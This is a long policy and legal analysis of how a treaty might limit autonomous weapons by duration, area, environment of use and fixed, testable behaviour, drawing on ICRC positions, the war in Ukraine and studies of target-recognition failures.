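A treaty could set fixed limits on how long a weapon may operate and over what area, such as one hour and ten square kilometres. Engineers could build these limits into weapons, testers could check them, and a commander under pressure could not raise them. States have already accepted a numerical limit in the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which exempts certain weapons from its ban if, among other conditions, they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions.

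A limit on the number of submunitions in a shell is easier to defend than a limit on how many minutes a weapon may operate. Anyone can count the submunitions, and the count is the same wherever the shell is fired. The danger to civilians in a given period depends on the location. A weapon may operate for an hour over the open ocean without endangering any civilians, while ten minutes above a market may endanger hundreds. A single time limit would be too strict for the ocean or too loose for the market, and governments with different geography and enemies would disagree about which mistake to make.

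The alternative is a contextual limit, under which the user must restrict the area, duration and number of strikes to whatever allows a sound legal judgement in the circumstances. This fits the law better, because the permitted time would depend on how quickly the user's information goes out of date. It also suits the if-then rules that Amoroso and Tamburrini propose. Like those rules, it depends on the commander's own judgement, so others will find it hard to prove afterwards that two hours was unreasonable when one would have been acceptable.

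Combining fixed ceilings with limits set by users seems more promising than either alone. States could agree on ceilings for a few broad settings, such as the high seas and populated areas, and require users to set tighter limits whenever their information doesn't justify the full ceiling. They could also require every activation to have a stated area, end time and maximum number of strikes, which the weapon records. An investigator could then compare these limits with what the commander knew, though this would not guarantee good choices.

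Under a one-hour time limit, a commander could reactivate the weapon every hour and keep it searching for targets all day. The limit would still work as intended if the commander checked new information and made a fresh judgement each time, but it would achieve very little if an aide reactivated the weapon by routine. A treaty would need to require a new assessment for each activation, and even then it could not ensure that anyone made it carefully.

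### The military case for long missions

Suppressing air defences is the hardest case for tight limits. Radar crews know that transmitting makes them a target, so they switch off, move and switch on again when aircraft approach. A munition that can wait for hours threatens them the whole time. If they keep their radars off to survive, the attacker's aircraft can pass even though the munition has hit nothing. A ten-minute limit would remove most of this effect, because the crews could wait for it to expire.

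Jamming strengthens the argument, because an army may need weapons that can search far behind the front without a communications link. Autonomy is most valuable to the armed forces in these conditions, but the user also learns least after launch and may be unable to cancel the attack.

Supporters of limits can partly answer this objection, because a munition can fly for a long time without being free to strike the whole time. It could cross friendly territory with its attack function off, then use its own clock to search only during a planned air raid, without needing a link. Several munitions launched in turn could also keep up the threat, each with a short active period based on newer information. This would cost more, and it would not help an army that had no idea when the radars would appear.

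How strict these limits should be also depends on the target. Boulanin and colleagues describe controls as ways to reduce or compensate for unpredictability, so a strict limit in one respect may justify a looser one in another. For example, a long search for air-defence radars in thinly populated country is easier to justify than an equally long search for lorries. This is a reason to vary the limits, but it gives little support to removing them.

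Missions over a wide area also endanger the army that launches them. Its own troops may advance into the search area, or an ally may move a radar there that resembles the target. Gallego warns that enemies could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian harm, and that the United States could lose access to bases abroad after such incidents. Commanders therefore have their own reasons to limit a mission's area and duration, but limits set for those reasons protect civilians only where military and civilian interests coincide.

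### Many weapons at once

Limits on each weapon don't limit the total number of strikes when an army launches hundreds of weapons. A loitering munition that destroys itself on impact can make only one strike, but a hundred of them can make a hundred. If they share software, they probably share its flaws, and one misleading target profile could cause the same mistake across the whole group. The ICRC therefore refers to the number of strikes in a single operation. A treaty would have to define "operation", or a commander could evade the limit by dividing one launch of a hundred munitions into ten launches of ten.

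Large numbers of weapons also make strikes harder for the user to judge. A commander might be able to think through the likely strikes of five drones, each in a known valley, but would have to judge five hundred spread across a province mostly by averages. The legal duty is not reduced as the group grows, at least if every strike is a separate attack. Weapons that coordinate may also behave in ways they would not alone.

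But using more weapons can also make the limits easier to keep. If one drone takes five minutes to search a square kilometre, it would need more than eight hours to search a hundred, and by then the user's information about the last squares would be badly out of date. A hundred drones with one square each could search the same area in five minutes. The user could then rely on a recent survey of the whole area, and could leave out any squares that contained a school or a hospital.

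Whether armies use large groups this way will depend on what they want from them. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the Pentagon aims for a new command for drones and other unmanned systems to begin operating by October 2027. The command's approved mission includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and delivering "persistent combat power". Unmanned systems need not be autonomous weapons, but if such a force relies on autonomy to stay over an area for long periods, it will combine large numbers with long duration and lose the advantage of the five-minute search.

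## Environments of use

A ten-minute search of one square kilometre could meet strict limits on area and duration even if there were a market there. The ICRC therefore also wants to limit the situations in which armed forces use autonomous weapons. In an August statement to the Geneva experts, the ICRC (2021) suggested, as an example, allowing them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. In its 2025 position paper, the ICRC made this example a recommendation.

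### What "not present" could mean

Under international humanitarian law, everything that is not a military objective is a civilian object, including fences, orchards and telephone cables. Read literally, a rule against using autonomous weapons where civilian objects are present would confine them to open water and bare ground. A more workable reading would cover only civilian objects that might trigger the weapon or whose loss would do people real harm. States would have to specify which objects count in the text of a treaty.

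They would also have to settle how large the empty area must be. A civilian car could trigger a strike anywhere the sensors search, and blast and fragments could hurt people beyond the search area. If a weapon searches a square one kilometre across and its fragments fly 200 metres, the user has to know that nearly two square kilometres are clear.

Weaker versions of the rule are possible. The table shows how four versions would apply to a weapon that searches for and attacks tanks in a valley where one family still lives on a farm.

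| Version | Condition of use | Result in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | No civilians or civilian objects | Forbidden |
| Concentrations | Not in towns, villages, camps or similar gatherings of civilians | Allowed |
| Perimeter | Only inside a boundary that the user has defined and controls | Allowed if soldiers hold the boundary |
| Risk reduction | Only with measures that lower the danger to civilians | Allowed if, for example, the user programs the weapon to avoid the farm |

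A rule against using autonomous weapons in concentrations of civilians would resemble the existing restriction on incendiary weapons. An officer could usually apply it with a map, but it would not protect a family on an isolated farm. A perimeter protects civilians only if somebody knows who was inside when the soldiers closed it. A rule requiring forces to reduce the risk to civilians would add little to the existing duty to take feasible precautions, unless a treaty named particular steps, such as an aerial survey within the past hour.

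### Choosing an empty place or making one

A commander can look for a place without civilians or try to keep civilians out of a place they normally use. Boulanin and colleagues count both as control over the environment, but the two fail in different ways. A stretch of ocean far from any shipping lane tends to stay empty without anyone's effort because few people have a reason to go there, so the danger is that the commander's information is wrong. People removed from a village have reasons to go back, such as homes, animals and elderly relatives, and they will do so once soldiers stop guarding it.

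Armed forces can use radar to monitor an exclusion zone at sea or in the air, and can warn approaching craft by radio. On land, signs and fences did not do enough to protect civilians from landmines. Patrols protect civilians better because they can find people who never received the warning, but soldiers may be unable to patrol during a battle, and their own vehicles might trigger the weapon.

Boulanin and colleagues list four characteristics of an environment that affect how much control a user needs:

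- **Predictability** depends on the size of the area, who is there, and how it might change during the attack.
- **Observability** depends on whether the user can inspect the area beforehand and keep watching it afterwards.
- **Controllability** is the user's ability to keep protected people out, including soldiers who surrender or are wounded during the attack.
- **Adversarial character** is the enemy's ability to interfere, for example by jamming the link to a surveillance drone.

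Restricting autonomous weapons to naturally empty places relies mainly on those places being predictable, while restricting them to cleared areas relies mainly on the areas being controllable. Where an environment is hard to predict or control, Boulanin and colleagues would rely more on restricting the weapon itself and on human supervision.

They also insist that controlling the environment does not release users from their duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. People who stay in a declared zone may be bedridden, may not have heard the announcement, or may have nowhere else to go. They are still civilians, so a commander has to find out whether people have left. Armies also may not clear an area just to make a weapon easier to use. In occupied territory, the Fourth Geneva Convention permits an evacuation only if the population's security or imperative military reasons demand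 it.

### Sea, air, desert and border

The table compares seven settings. Its distances show how far beyond the edge of the area a user would have to look before activating a weapon for ten minutes. They assume typical speeds.

| Setting | What the weapon might mistake for a target | Distance civilians can cover in ten minutes | Can the user confirm that civilians are absent, and keep them out? |
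|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | Merchant ships, fishing boats | 4.6 km (ship at 15 knots) | Usually, away from shipping lanes |
| Undersea | Research submersibles, ships overhead | 4.6 km or less | Hard to observe, but civilian craft are rare |
| Air defence over a ship | Airliners, helicopters | 150 km (airliner at 900 km/h) | Usually, if no air route is near |
| Desert | Lorries, pickups, aid convoys | 13 km (vehicle at 80 km/h) | Easy to check, hard to close off |
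| Front line | Cars, ambulances, farm machinery | 8 km (car at 50 km/h) | Sometimes, for a small area and a short time |
| Border strip | Tractors, people crossing on foot | 0.8 km (on foot) | On the user's own side |
| City | Buses, delivery vans, ambulances | They are already there | Almost never |

The **open sea** is easier to check for civilians because large merchant ships normally broadcast their identity and position, although small fishing boats often don't. **Under the sea**, a user can observe much less and has to assume that no civilians are present, since they hardly ever go there. That assumption is reasonable in deep water but weaker beneath a busy strait, where a surface ship might trigger a badly designed weapon.

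The sky can be busy even where the sea is empty, which complicates **air defence over a ship**. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew mistook it for a fighter. An automatic system with the same poor information could make the same mistake. A close-in gun reaches only a few kilometres, so it cannot hit an airliner at cruising height, but a long-range missile can. A ship that fires such missiles automatically therefore needs a much larger area of empty sky.

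In a **desert**, a surveillance drone can detect a lorry from far away, but nobody can fence thousands of square kilometres. Herders and migrants may never hear a warning, and smugglers may avoid the roads where soldiers would expect traffic. Still, traffic is sparse, so a survey just before activation gives good assurance, for a short time, that no civilians are present.

A **border strip** is one of the better places on land for keeping civilians out, because an army can fence it, clear its own side and watch it continuously. Farmers and walkers learn to stay away, so a person who does cross is quite likely to be a refugee or a deserter. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the robotic sentry guns in use in 2020 handed control to a human operator once they had detected a target. The ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel weapons would forbid automatic fire at people there, but a strip that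 no civilian vehicle can enter may suit a weapon that attacks only tanks.

### The front in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced a belt of land that might seem to meet the ICRC's condition. *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (Myre, 2026) describes the belt as about 10 to 20 miles wide on both sides of a front line more than 700 miles long. Most of the war's casualties occur there. Taras Myshak, the spokesman for a Ukrainian assault brigade, told NPR that the belt was full of Russian drones, mines and artillery, with "nonstop reconnaissance and surveillance". The front has barely moved in four years, so civilians have had a long time to leave.

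Some civilians remain in areas that drones can reach. The Insider has described residents fleeing the border areas of the Dnipropetrovsk region as Russian troops advanced, with drones flying right above the shops. Tu.no published a photograph of a human-piloted Russian drone caught in a safety net over a road in Druzhkivka, a town in the Donetsk region. The road is evidently still in use, although the photograph doesn't show how much of the traffic is civilian.

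A belt of this size cannot count as a single empty place. Even a strip 10 miles wide along one side of the front covers about 18,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Kuwait. "Not present" also cannot mean that the authorities have told everyone to leave. If it means that so few civilians remain that the military advantage outweighs the danger to them, the rule only repeats the proportionality requirement. The most defensible reading is that the user has checked a particular piece of ground shortly before activation and has good reason to believe that no civilian is there or will arrive while the weapon is active.

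The size of that piece of ground matters a great deal. Suppose one civilian remains for every ten square kilometres, an invented figure, and people are scattered independently. If the expected number of civilians in an area is *m*, the chance that there are none is *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>. If a survey that would spot nine people in ten finds nobody, *m* falls to a tenth of its earlier value.

| Area | Chance that it is empty, before a survey | Chance that it is empty, after a survey finds nobody |
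|---|---|---|
| 0.5 square km | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 square km | 14% | 82% |

A small field could therefore meet the condition while the district around it does not. But people cluster in villages, so a remote field is safer than these figures suggest and a village is more dangerous. People also shelter in cellars, where a drone's camera cannot see them, so a survey is least reliable near houses.

The reported experiment near Bakhmut shows how much civilians' safety can depend on where an autonomous weapon is used. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) puts the number of drones at ten and quotes their developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". According to Сизов, the drones were to attack any target they found. If that is accurate, the target profile offered civilians little protection, and their safety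 depended almost entirely on there being no civilians in the area. The dead were reportedly soldiers, but that is not evidence that anyone had good grounds beforehand to expect no civilian deaths.

Сизов also reports that human-piloted drones inspected the area after the attack. If pilots could fly drones over it then, they could probably have done so just before the attack too. In that case, the duty to take feasible precautions would have required them to do so, unless other surveillance was already good enough.

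Sometimes a survey flight is impossible. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when jamming cuts off a drone behind enemy lines, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike, and that the latest Geneva draft does not deal adequately with these unobserved environments. The proposed remedy is to make states and manufacturers liable. A strict rule on environments would apply before the strike, by requiring commanders to leave the weapon off if they could not find out whether an area was empty. This would restrict armies in jammed areas, where they most want autonomy. They could still use the weapon there for a short period if they had surveyed the area recently, before the jamming began.

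In July 2026, a Russian drone flying over the city of Zaporizhzhia killed three civilians after hitting a building on its way to a petrol station. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), investigators believe that an operator programs such drones to fly towards a specific place and that the drones pick a final target only on the approach. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.

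A tighter limit on area would not have helped much, because the area in which this drone could choose a target was apparently already small. Better target recognition would not have helped either, because the drone crashed before it reached a target. A drone on its way to a military radar could have hit the same building. If the drone had crashed in an empty field, it would have killed nobody. Keeping weapons away from civilians protects them against faults in steering, fuses and aim, which a limit on targets does not address.

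The absence rule and the rule on concentrations would both have forbidden the attack. A perimeter rule might not have if Russia had defined the perimeter as the petrol station's grounds, although it could hardly claim to control a boundary inside an enemy city. According to Ukraine, Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Meduza also reports that Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets, with no reported deaths so far. Crimea has towns and roads too, so the absence rule would require Ukraine to establish that each test area was empty.

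### Cities and indirect harm

The ICRC warned in 2021 that armed forces were interested in using autonomous weapons in urban areas, where civilians would be most at risk. Walls hide people from sensors, and a family can step out into the street within seconds. A user might verify that a walled military compound contained no civilians, but the blast from a strike could still reach the flats across the road. Evacuating the neighbourhood would help, but some people usually stay behind.

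Harm in a city can also spread beyond the blast. The ICRC says that a proportionality judgement must include indirect or "reverberating" effects that the attack causes and that are reasonably foreseeable, no matter how far away or how much later they occur. For example, a strike that destroys a transformer may stop the pumps that supply a district with drinking water. A hospital may switch to its generator and run out of fuel a few days later, and patients could die even though nobody was near the explosion.

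Attackers often want some of these effects. *Crimea strikes could rise sevenfold if Western funds came faster* (Arhirova, 2026) reports that Ukraine's drone forces have been striking rail bridges, oil depots and power infrastructure in Crimea to disrupt supplies and blind Russian air defences. That campaign is not evidence about autonomous weapons in particular. But the electricity that runs a radar may also run a clinic, so cutting it can both give the attacker a military advantage and harm civilians.

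Under the ICRC's reading of the limit on targets, an autonomous weapon could not attack a power station. It could still attack a mobile radar that had stopped beside a substation, and its user might not know that the substation supplied a hospital. Several strikes can also do far more harm together than separately. If a hospital has two power lines, losing either one may make no difference, but losing both would leave it dependent on its generator. A user who judged each possible strike on its own would miss this.

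The ICRC's rule covers "civilian objects" as well as civilians, which matters because damage to infrastructure can harm people elsewhere. If a radar stands beside an electrical substation in a field, there may be nobody within a kilometre, so a rule that mentioned only civilians would allow an attack on the radar despite the risk to the substation. Under a rule that also covers important civilian objects, users would need maps of power lines, water mains and pumping stations as well as images showing where people are. An enemy's maps are hard to obtain and may be out of date, which is another reason to keep these weapons out of cities.

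### Objections to the absolute rule

Taken literally, the absence rule would stop a government from using an automatic system to shoot down missiles above its own cities. The rule would apply even though this use is defensive, because defensive acts also count as attacks. Requiring a human to approve each interception would solve the problem only when there was time to do so.

Limits on using autonomous weapons in populated areas should make an exception for weapons that can engage only incoming munitions. The people below are already in danger from an incoming missile, and shooting it down will usually reduce that danger even if some debris falls on them. An autonomous weapon that searches a city for vehicles, by contrast, creates a new danger. The exception should still require defenders to keep civilian aircraft away and, where they have a choice, to intercept missiles over thinly populated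 ground. It should not cover systems that automatically fire back at the launch site, which might be a schoolyard.

A broader objection is that existing law already accepts some risk to civilians. The proportionality rule allows a commander to attack a tank beside a farmhouse if the expected civilian harm is not excessive, but the absence rule would forbid doing so with an autonomous weapon. The objection is correct about the law, as the ICRC accepts.

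A stricter rule would allow autonomous weapons only in areas with no civilians or important civilian objects. The argument for it is that users who do not know when or where the strikes will happen are badly placed to judge proportionality. In such areas the expected civilian harm is close to zero, so users would only have to check whether civilians or important civilian objects are present, instead of making a difficult judgement. However, armies would have to give up some lawful attacks or carry them out with weapons that a person aims.

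An enemy might also exploit the rule by parking its tanks beside occupied houses. IHL already forbids using civilians as shields, but some armed groups do it anyway. The tanks would gain protection only from autonomous weapons, but that may be enough if jamming has left the attacker with few other weapons that work.

Governments that reject the absolute rule for these reasons could still accept a ban on using autonomous weapons within concentrations of civilians, with the same exception for missile defence. This ban would have covered the attack in Zaporizhzhia, and investigators could check compliance from the location of the strike. People on isolated farms would still depend on the commander's judgement, so the ban would work better if it also required a recent survey of any inhabited countryside before a weapon is activated.

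## Predictable and fixed behaviour

A commander who limits an autonomous weapon to attacking tanks in an empty valley for ten minutes still relies on it to behave as it did in tests. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. According to the ICRC, the Geneva experts' draft of July 2026 would require autonomous weapons to operate in a predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable way. Some proposals would also prohibit weapons from changing their own targets or mission parameters, for example by learning during use.

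### What the terms mean

These words overlap in everyday speech, but engineers use them for different things.

| Quality | Meaning | A weapon without it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | The user can foresee what the weapon will do in given conditions | A drone that usually finds the right target but chooses a route nobody can foresee |
| Reliability | The weapon consistently does what its makers intended, in the conditions they specified | A mine whose fuse fails one time in five |
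| Explainability | People can say why the weapon produced a particular result | A classifier that recognises tanks well for reasons nobody has worked out |
| Traceability | Investigators can reconstruct what the weapon did, with which software and on whose settings | A munition that keeps its only records on board and destroys them on impact |

A weapon can be easy to explain but unreliable, like the mine, or reliable without being explained, like the classifier. It can also be predictable on average but not in each case. If trials show that a weapon mistakes 2 lorries in 100 for guns, its user can estimate how many mistakes it will make among thousands of lorries, but cannot tell whether it will strike a particular one.

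Fixed behaviour cannot replace limits on targets, time and place because, as Boulanin and colleagues point out, even a weapon that follows fixed rules has different effects in different surroundings.

Investigators need traceability to find the cause of a wrongful strike and prevent another, though it does not prevent the first. Jamming may stop a munition from transmitting its records before it explodes, but records made before launch, such as the software version, the settings and the name of the officer who approved them, are easier to keep.

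The ICRC's wording leaves some doubt about whether a weapon would be banned for lacking any one of these qualities or only for lacking all of them. In the summary of the ICRC position paper, the proposed ban covers weapons that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict "or" explain, while the full text uses "and". A weapon that works predictably for unexplained reasons might be lawful under one version and banned under the other. A treaty would have to settle this, because much image recognition now relies on neural networks, software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. If "explain" means tracing each result to its causes, few of these networks would meet the requirement.

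### How an error travels from sensor to strike

A drone that searches for self-propelled guns with a thermal camera has to record a usable picture, recognise the gun, determine whether the match is good enough, and hit the target.

A thermal camera records heat, so a gun that has stood in a field all night may look much like the field. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, tested drone-detection software on thermal images. Their reference detector missed 38% of the drones that differed in temperature from their surroundings and 65% of those that did not. In another recording, the image contrast shifted abruptly, probably because the camera had adjusted itself, and the detector lost a drone that was still visible. Testers can find such faults by trying the camera at different hours and temperatures, but they cannot try every combination of weather,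 ground and engine heat.

The drone's classifier then compares the picture with patterns from its training and scores each type of vehicle on its list. If the training pictures included no crane lorries, a crane lorry may score highly as a gun because a gun is the closest match on the list. Testers will catch this mistake only if they think to show the drone a crane lorry.

The drone strikes if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold prevents some wrongful strikes but makes the drone miss more real targets. Two of the detectors that Lenhard and colleagues tested show this trade-off. One missed 42% of the drones, and 37% of its alarms were false. The other missed 54%, but only 3% of its alarms were false.

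A high threshold gives less protection against unfamiliar objects. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) explains that a classifier can assign very high confidence to something it has never seen if it resembles something on its list. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) measured this effect in photographs of birds. The classifier wrongly accepted 16% of all unknown examples as known, but 44% of the unknown examples it scored at 0.9 or more. Although the test used birds rather than vehicles, a weapon that strikes only when its score is high would be exposed to the same kind of error.

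Trials can measure how often a weapon recognises guns and how often it mistakes lorries for them, but the results of a mission also depend on what is in the area. A weapon that recognises 90% of guns and mistakes 2% of lorries for guns would strike 90 guns and 2 lorries on a test range with 100 of each. In a district with 10 guns and 1,000 lorries, the same error rates would lead it to strike 9 guns and 20 lorries, so more than two-thirds of its strikes would hit lorries.

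The last step, hitting the target, is the easiest to test, because live firing shows how far from its aim point a munition usually lands. But good aim cannot correct an earlier mistake, so if the classifier misidentifies a lorry as a target, an accurate munition will destroy it.

### Recognition in unfamiliar conditions

Researchers measure how well recognition software handles change by training it on one set of pictures and testing it on another. The following studies used public or simulated pictures rather than weapons in service, so they are better evidence of how recognition can fail than of how often a particular weapon would fail.

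An image-recognition network can learn to identify a vehicle from the ground around it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, used a standard collection of radar images of ten military vehicles, on which a modern network identifies 99% of the vehicles correctly. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle in every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and trained and tested the network again. It still identified 73% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, because the training and test images shared the same ground clutter.

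A network that depends on such clues may pass every test on those pictures and fail elsewhere. This risk is the best practical argument for explainability. Shaya cites earlier work by Heiligers and Huizing, who mapped which parts of the picture influenced a network that was 97.6% accurate and found that it relied on the ground for six of the ten vehicles. Such a map can show testers that a good score may not hold on other pictures, though it does not fully explain a result.

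Shaya also used a newer collection of 40 types of civilian vehicle. After training on two simple scenes, the network was right 97% of the time on other images from those scenes, but only 23% in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Hiding the background raised accuracy in these new scenes to 31%, so misleading scenery explained only part of the loss. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper that introduced the collection, shows that even the same SUV at the same angle produced a different radar signature in each scene. A larger network first trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, at 17%.

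These figures overstate the danger in one respect, because confusing two models of SUV does not matter in law. A weapon might need only to tell tanks from everything else, which is easier. But the figures are still evidence that accuracy in one place can be a poor guide to accuracy in another. Similarly, Lenhard and colleagues tested a thermal detector that missed 12% of drones over water and 68% in urban areas. It also mistook aircraft for drones, which would be dangerous if it controlled an automatic gun defending a base near an airport.

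Accuracy also depends on the viewing angle. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect radar most strongly. Networks that Shaya trained at a single downward viewing angle were right 83% to 89% of the time at that angle. Across all the combinations of training angles Shaya tried, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away.

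*RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss in infrared pictures from drones. It measures mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well software finds, names and locates objects. The detector scored 63 on familiar collections of pictures, 51 on a similar new collection, and 26 on a new one filmed from much lower down. Adding real infrared pictures from the new collections to the detector's training raised the last two scores to 68 and 52, so much of the loss came from unfamiliarity rather than the difficulty of the pictures. An army can film its own training grounds in every season, but it will seldom have such pictures of enemy territory before a war.

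Weather can make software miss targets or detect targets that aren't there, and the difference matters to civilians. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, added ten levels of artificial fog to clear videos of drones. The detector's score was 96% lower in the thickest fog than in clear air, and much of the drop came in light to moderate fog. Training on foggy images helped at every level but did not prevent the steep drop. The detector mostly missed drones, which would be bad for an air-defence crew but would not by itself cause a wrongful strike.

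Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, found a more dangerous pattern in simulated aerial pictures of a city. Their model was trained in clear weather, where 75% of its detections were correct. In the worst of three sets of pictures that mixed rain, snow, fog, dust and leaves, only 16% were correct. Adding rules that discarded suspicious detections, such as a pedestrian overlapping a vehicle, raised this to 54%, so nearly half of the remaining detections were still wrong.

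Camouflage adds to these problems even when people can still see the vehicle clearly. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle. It scored 87 on ordinary vehicles and 57 on camouflaged ones. Adding training pictures in which an AI image editor had painted on camouflage raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 70 without appreciably lowering the score on ordinary ones. Most of the difficulty was in telling similar military types apart. Mistaking one enemy tank for another does not break the rule of distinction, but mistaking an allied tank for an enemy one would be disastrous for the army concerned.

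Recognition software is improving, and larger models may do better than most of those in these studies. Still, the best detector compared in *LiG-DETR* (2026) averaged only 29 out of 100 on drone pictures taken in sun, fog and rain, at dusk and at night, partly because the objects were tiny. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) adds that researchers cannot systematically separate the causes of failure with existing collections of aerial pictures. A tester may therefore learn that a detector fails in a new town without learning whether the light, the buildings or the vehicles caused the failure.

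### Learning and other changes during use

Engineers train most recognition software before anybody uses it, then freeze its settings and test that version. If the software keeps learning in the field, nobody has tested the later versions.

The ICRC considers such a weapon probably indiscriminate by nature because it could use force in ways its user did not foresee. A weapon that is indiscriminate by nature is unlawful whatever precautions its user takes.

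One objection to the claim is that other limits can still contain the effects. Suppose a navy builds a torpedo that learns during use, but confines it to a remote patch of ocean with no civilian vessels. The torpedo cannot hit a civilian vessel there, whatever it learns. The law judges a weapon by its normal or expected use, so it is hard to call this one indiscriminate if the navy intends to use it only there. The ICRC's conclusion is more convincing for weapons meant for general use on land.

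States could avoid this argument by agreeing to a treaty that bans weapons from learning during use. Armies would lose some ability to respond quickly, for instance when an enemy's radars start to transmit in a new way. They could still collect recordings, retrain the software between missions and test it before the next launch, which is slower but gives people a chance to check what the software has learned.

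The ban would need a clear boundary, because ordinary software also adjusts itself. A camera changes its contrast as the light changes, and a missile updates its estimate of a target's speed. These adjustments can cause errors, but testers can examine the fixed procedure behind them. It makes sense to confine the ban to learning that changes how the weapon selects or engages targets.

A weapon can also change its mission without learning anything. Suppose a loitering munition finds no radar in its area, and its program then extends the search by 20 kilometres. The programmer could have predicted this, but the commander who checked the original area for civilians may not know about it. A rule against weapons changing their own missions would forbid the extension. It should still allow the munition to stop early or skip part of its area, since these changes make the mission narrower than the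 one its user approved.

### Swarms

The weapons in a swarm respond to one another, so the group may behave in ways that no one programmed into any member. Engineers call this *emergent behaviour*. Suppose ten drones share what they detect, and each raises its own score for a target when a neighbour reports the same one. One drone detects a weak match between a bus and a troop carrier and reports it. Two neighbours raise their scores and report it too, and their reports push the first drone's score past the threshold for a strike. It strikes the bus, although the images from its own camera never produced a score that high.

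Testing a single drone would not reveal this fault, and testing the whole group is difficult. If each of ten drones can be in any of five states, the group has nearly ten million possible combinations of states, not counting variations in weather or terrain.

The ICRC says that people can predict how complex swarms will perform only in terms of probabilities, and doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate their effects. It concludes that "such machine learning-based" weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature. But emergent behaviour does not require machine learning. Drones that follow simple, fixed rules can still surprise their makers as a group, while a hundred drones that each search a separate square without exchanging information are no harder to understand than one.

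The ICRC's concern therefore applies most strongly to swarms whose members influence one another's choice of target. A treaty could let drones share their positions to avoid collisions, but forbid them to count one another's detections as evidence unless the whole group has passed realistic tests. This restriction would give up a benefit, because two cameras viewing a vehicle from different sides can sometimes correct each other's mistakes.

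### The comparison with artillery

Armies already use weapons whose effects they can predict only statistically. No gunner knows exactly where a particular shell will land, yet the law does not ban artillery on that ground. A defender of weapons that use machine learning can argue that an error rate measured in testing should be enough for those weapons too.

Large artillery errors are predictably rare. Gunners often describe a weapon's spread by the radius within which half of its shells land. In an idealised model with a circular spread, the chance that a shell lands more than *k* times that radius from the aim point is 2<sup>−*k*²</sup>. If the radius is 50 metres, about 1 shell in 16 lands more than 100 metres away, but only 1 in 65,536 lands more than 200 metres away. A commander can therefore protect a school by keeping the aim point far enough from it. Distance does not give the same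 protection against a classifier's errors, since it may classify a bus as a target even five kilometres from the nearest gun.

Copies of the same software also share its flaws. A wrong map reference similarly sends every artillery shell in a salvo to the wrong place, but an observer can often see the first shells land and correct the rest. There may be nobody to see what a drone has struck behind enemy lines.

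Shared errors make averages misleading. Suppose testers ran 95% of their trials in scenes like those Shaya's network was trained on and 5% in unfamiliar scenes. They would correctly report an average accuracy of about 93% for that mixture, but if the army fought entirely in unfamiliar scenes, the accuracy would be 23%.

It is also hard to put an upper limit on the error rate. If testers see no errors in *n* independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, so 3,000 trials without an error would put it below about 1 in 1,000. But if the trials are 3,000 pictures taken on 30 drives past the same vehicles, and all the pictures from one drive tend to succeed or fail together, the testers have closer to 30 independent trials and can claim only that the rate is below about 10%. Shaya kept to the collections' official divisions partly for this reason, since pictures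 of a vehicle from neighbouring angles are nearly duplicates. No number of trials gives much evidence about conditions that the testers left out.

An error rate measured in tests can be good enough when the conditions of use match those of the tests. A treaty could require users to stay within tested ranges of terrain, season, visibility and viewing angle. The weapon could measure some of these itself and not fire outside the tested ranges.

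Software meant to recognise unfamiliar pictures offers less assurance. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested four versions of one radar classifier on the same 1,345 pictures. One version flagged 45% as unfamiliar and another flagged 93%. A weapon that relied on such a check might strike or hold its fire depending on which version its makers had installed.

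### Legal review and updates

A legal review can establish how a particular version of a weapon performed in the conditions tested, and whether its normal or expected use would be lawful. The ICRC says that reviewers need to be able to understand, predict and explain how a weapon will operate. The Geneva draft would require tests in realistic and variable environments. Reviewers should ask for separate results from each environment, for trials with civilian vehicles that resemble the target, and for a test with the target removed from the pictures. They could then approve the weapon only for the conditions in which it performed well.

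Reviewers cannot test an autonomous weapon against a future enemy. The ICRC warns of unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's, and these may not appear until the two sides' weapons meet in combat. Reviewers should therefore reconsider their approval in light of reports from the field, even if nobody has changed the weapon.

The ICRC's test for whether a weapon needs a new review covers changes to the weapon's effects as well as its function. The table shows how that test applies to some likely updates.

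| Change | New review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repair to the radio, with no effect on targeting | Usually not | The weapon selects and engages targets as before |
| Battery that doubles the flight time | Yes | The weapon can search further and for longer |
| Lower threshold for striking | Yes | More wrong objects may trigger a strike |
| New camera with the same software | Yes | The software may read the new pictures less well |
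| Retraining on new pictures | Yes | Recognition of any type of vehicle may change |

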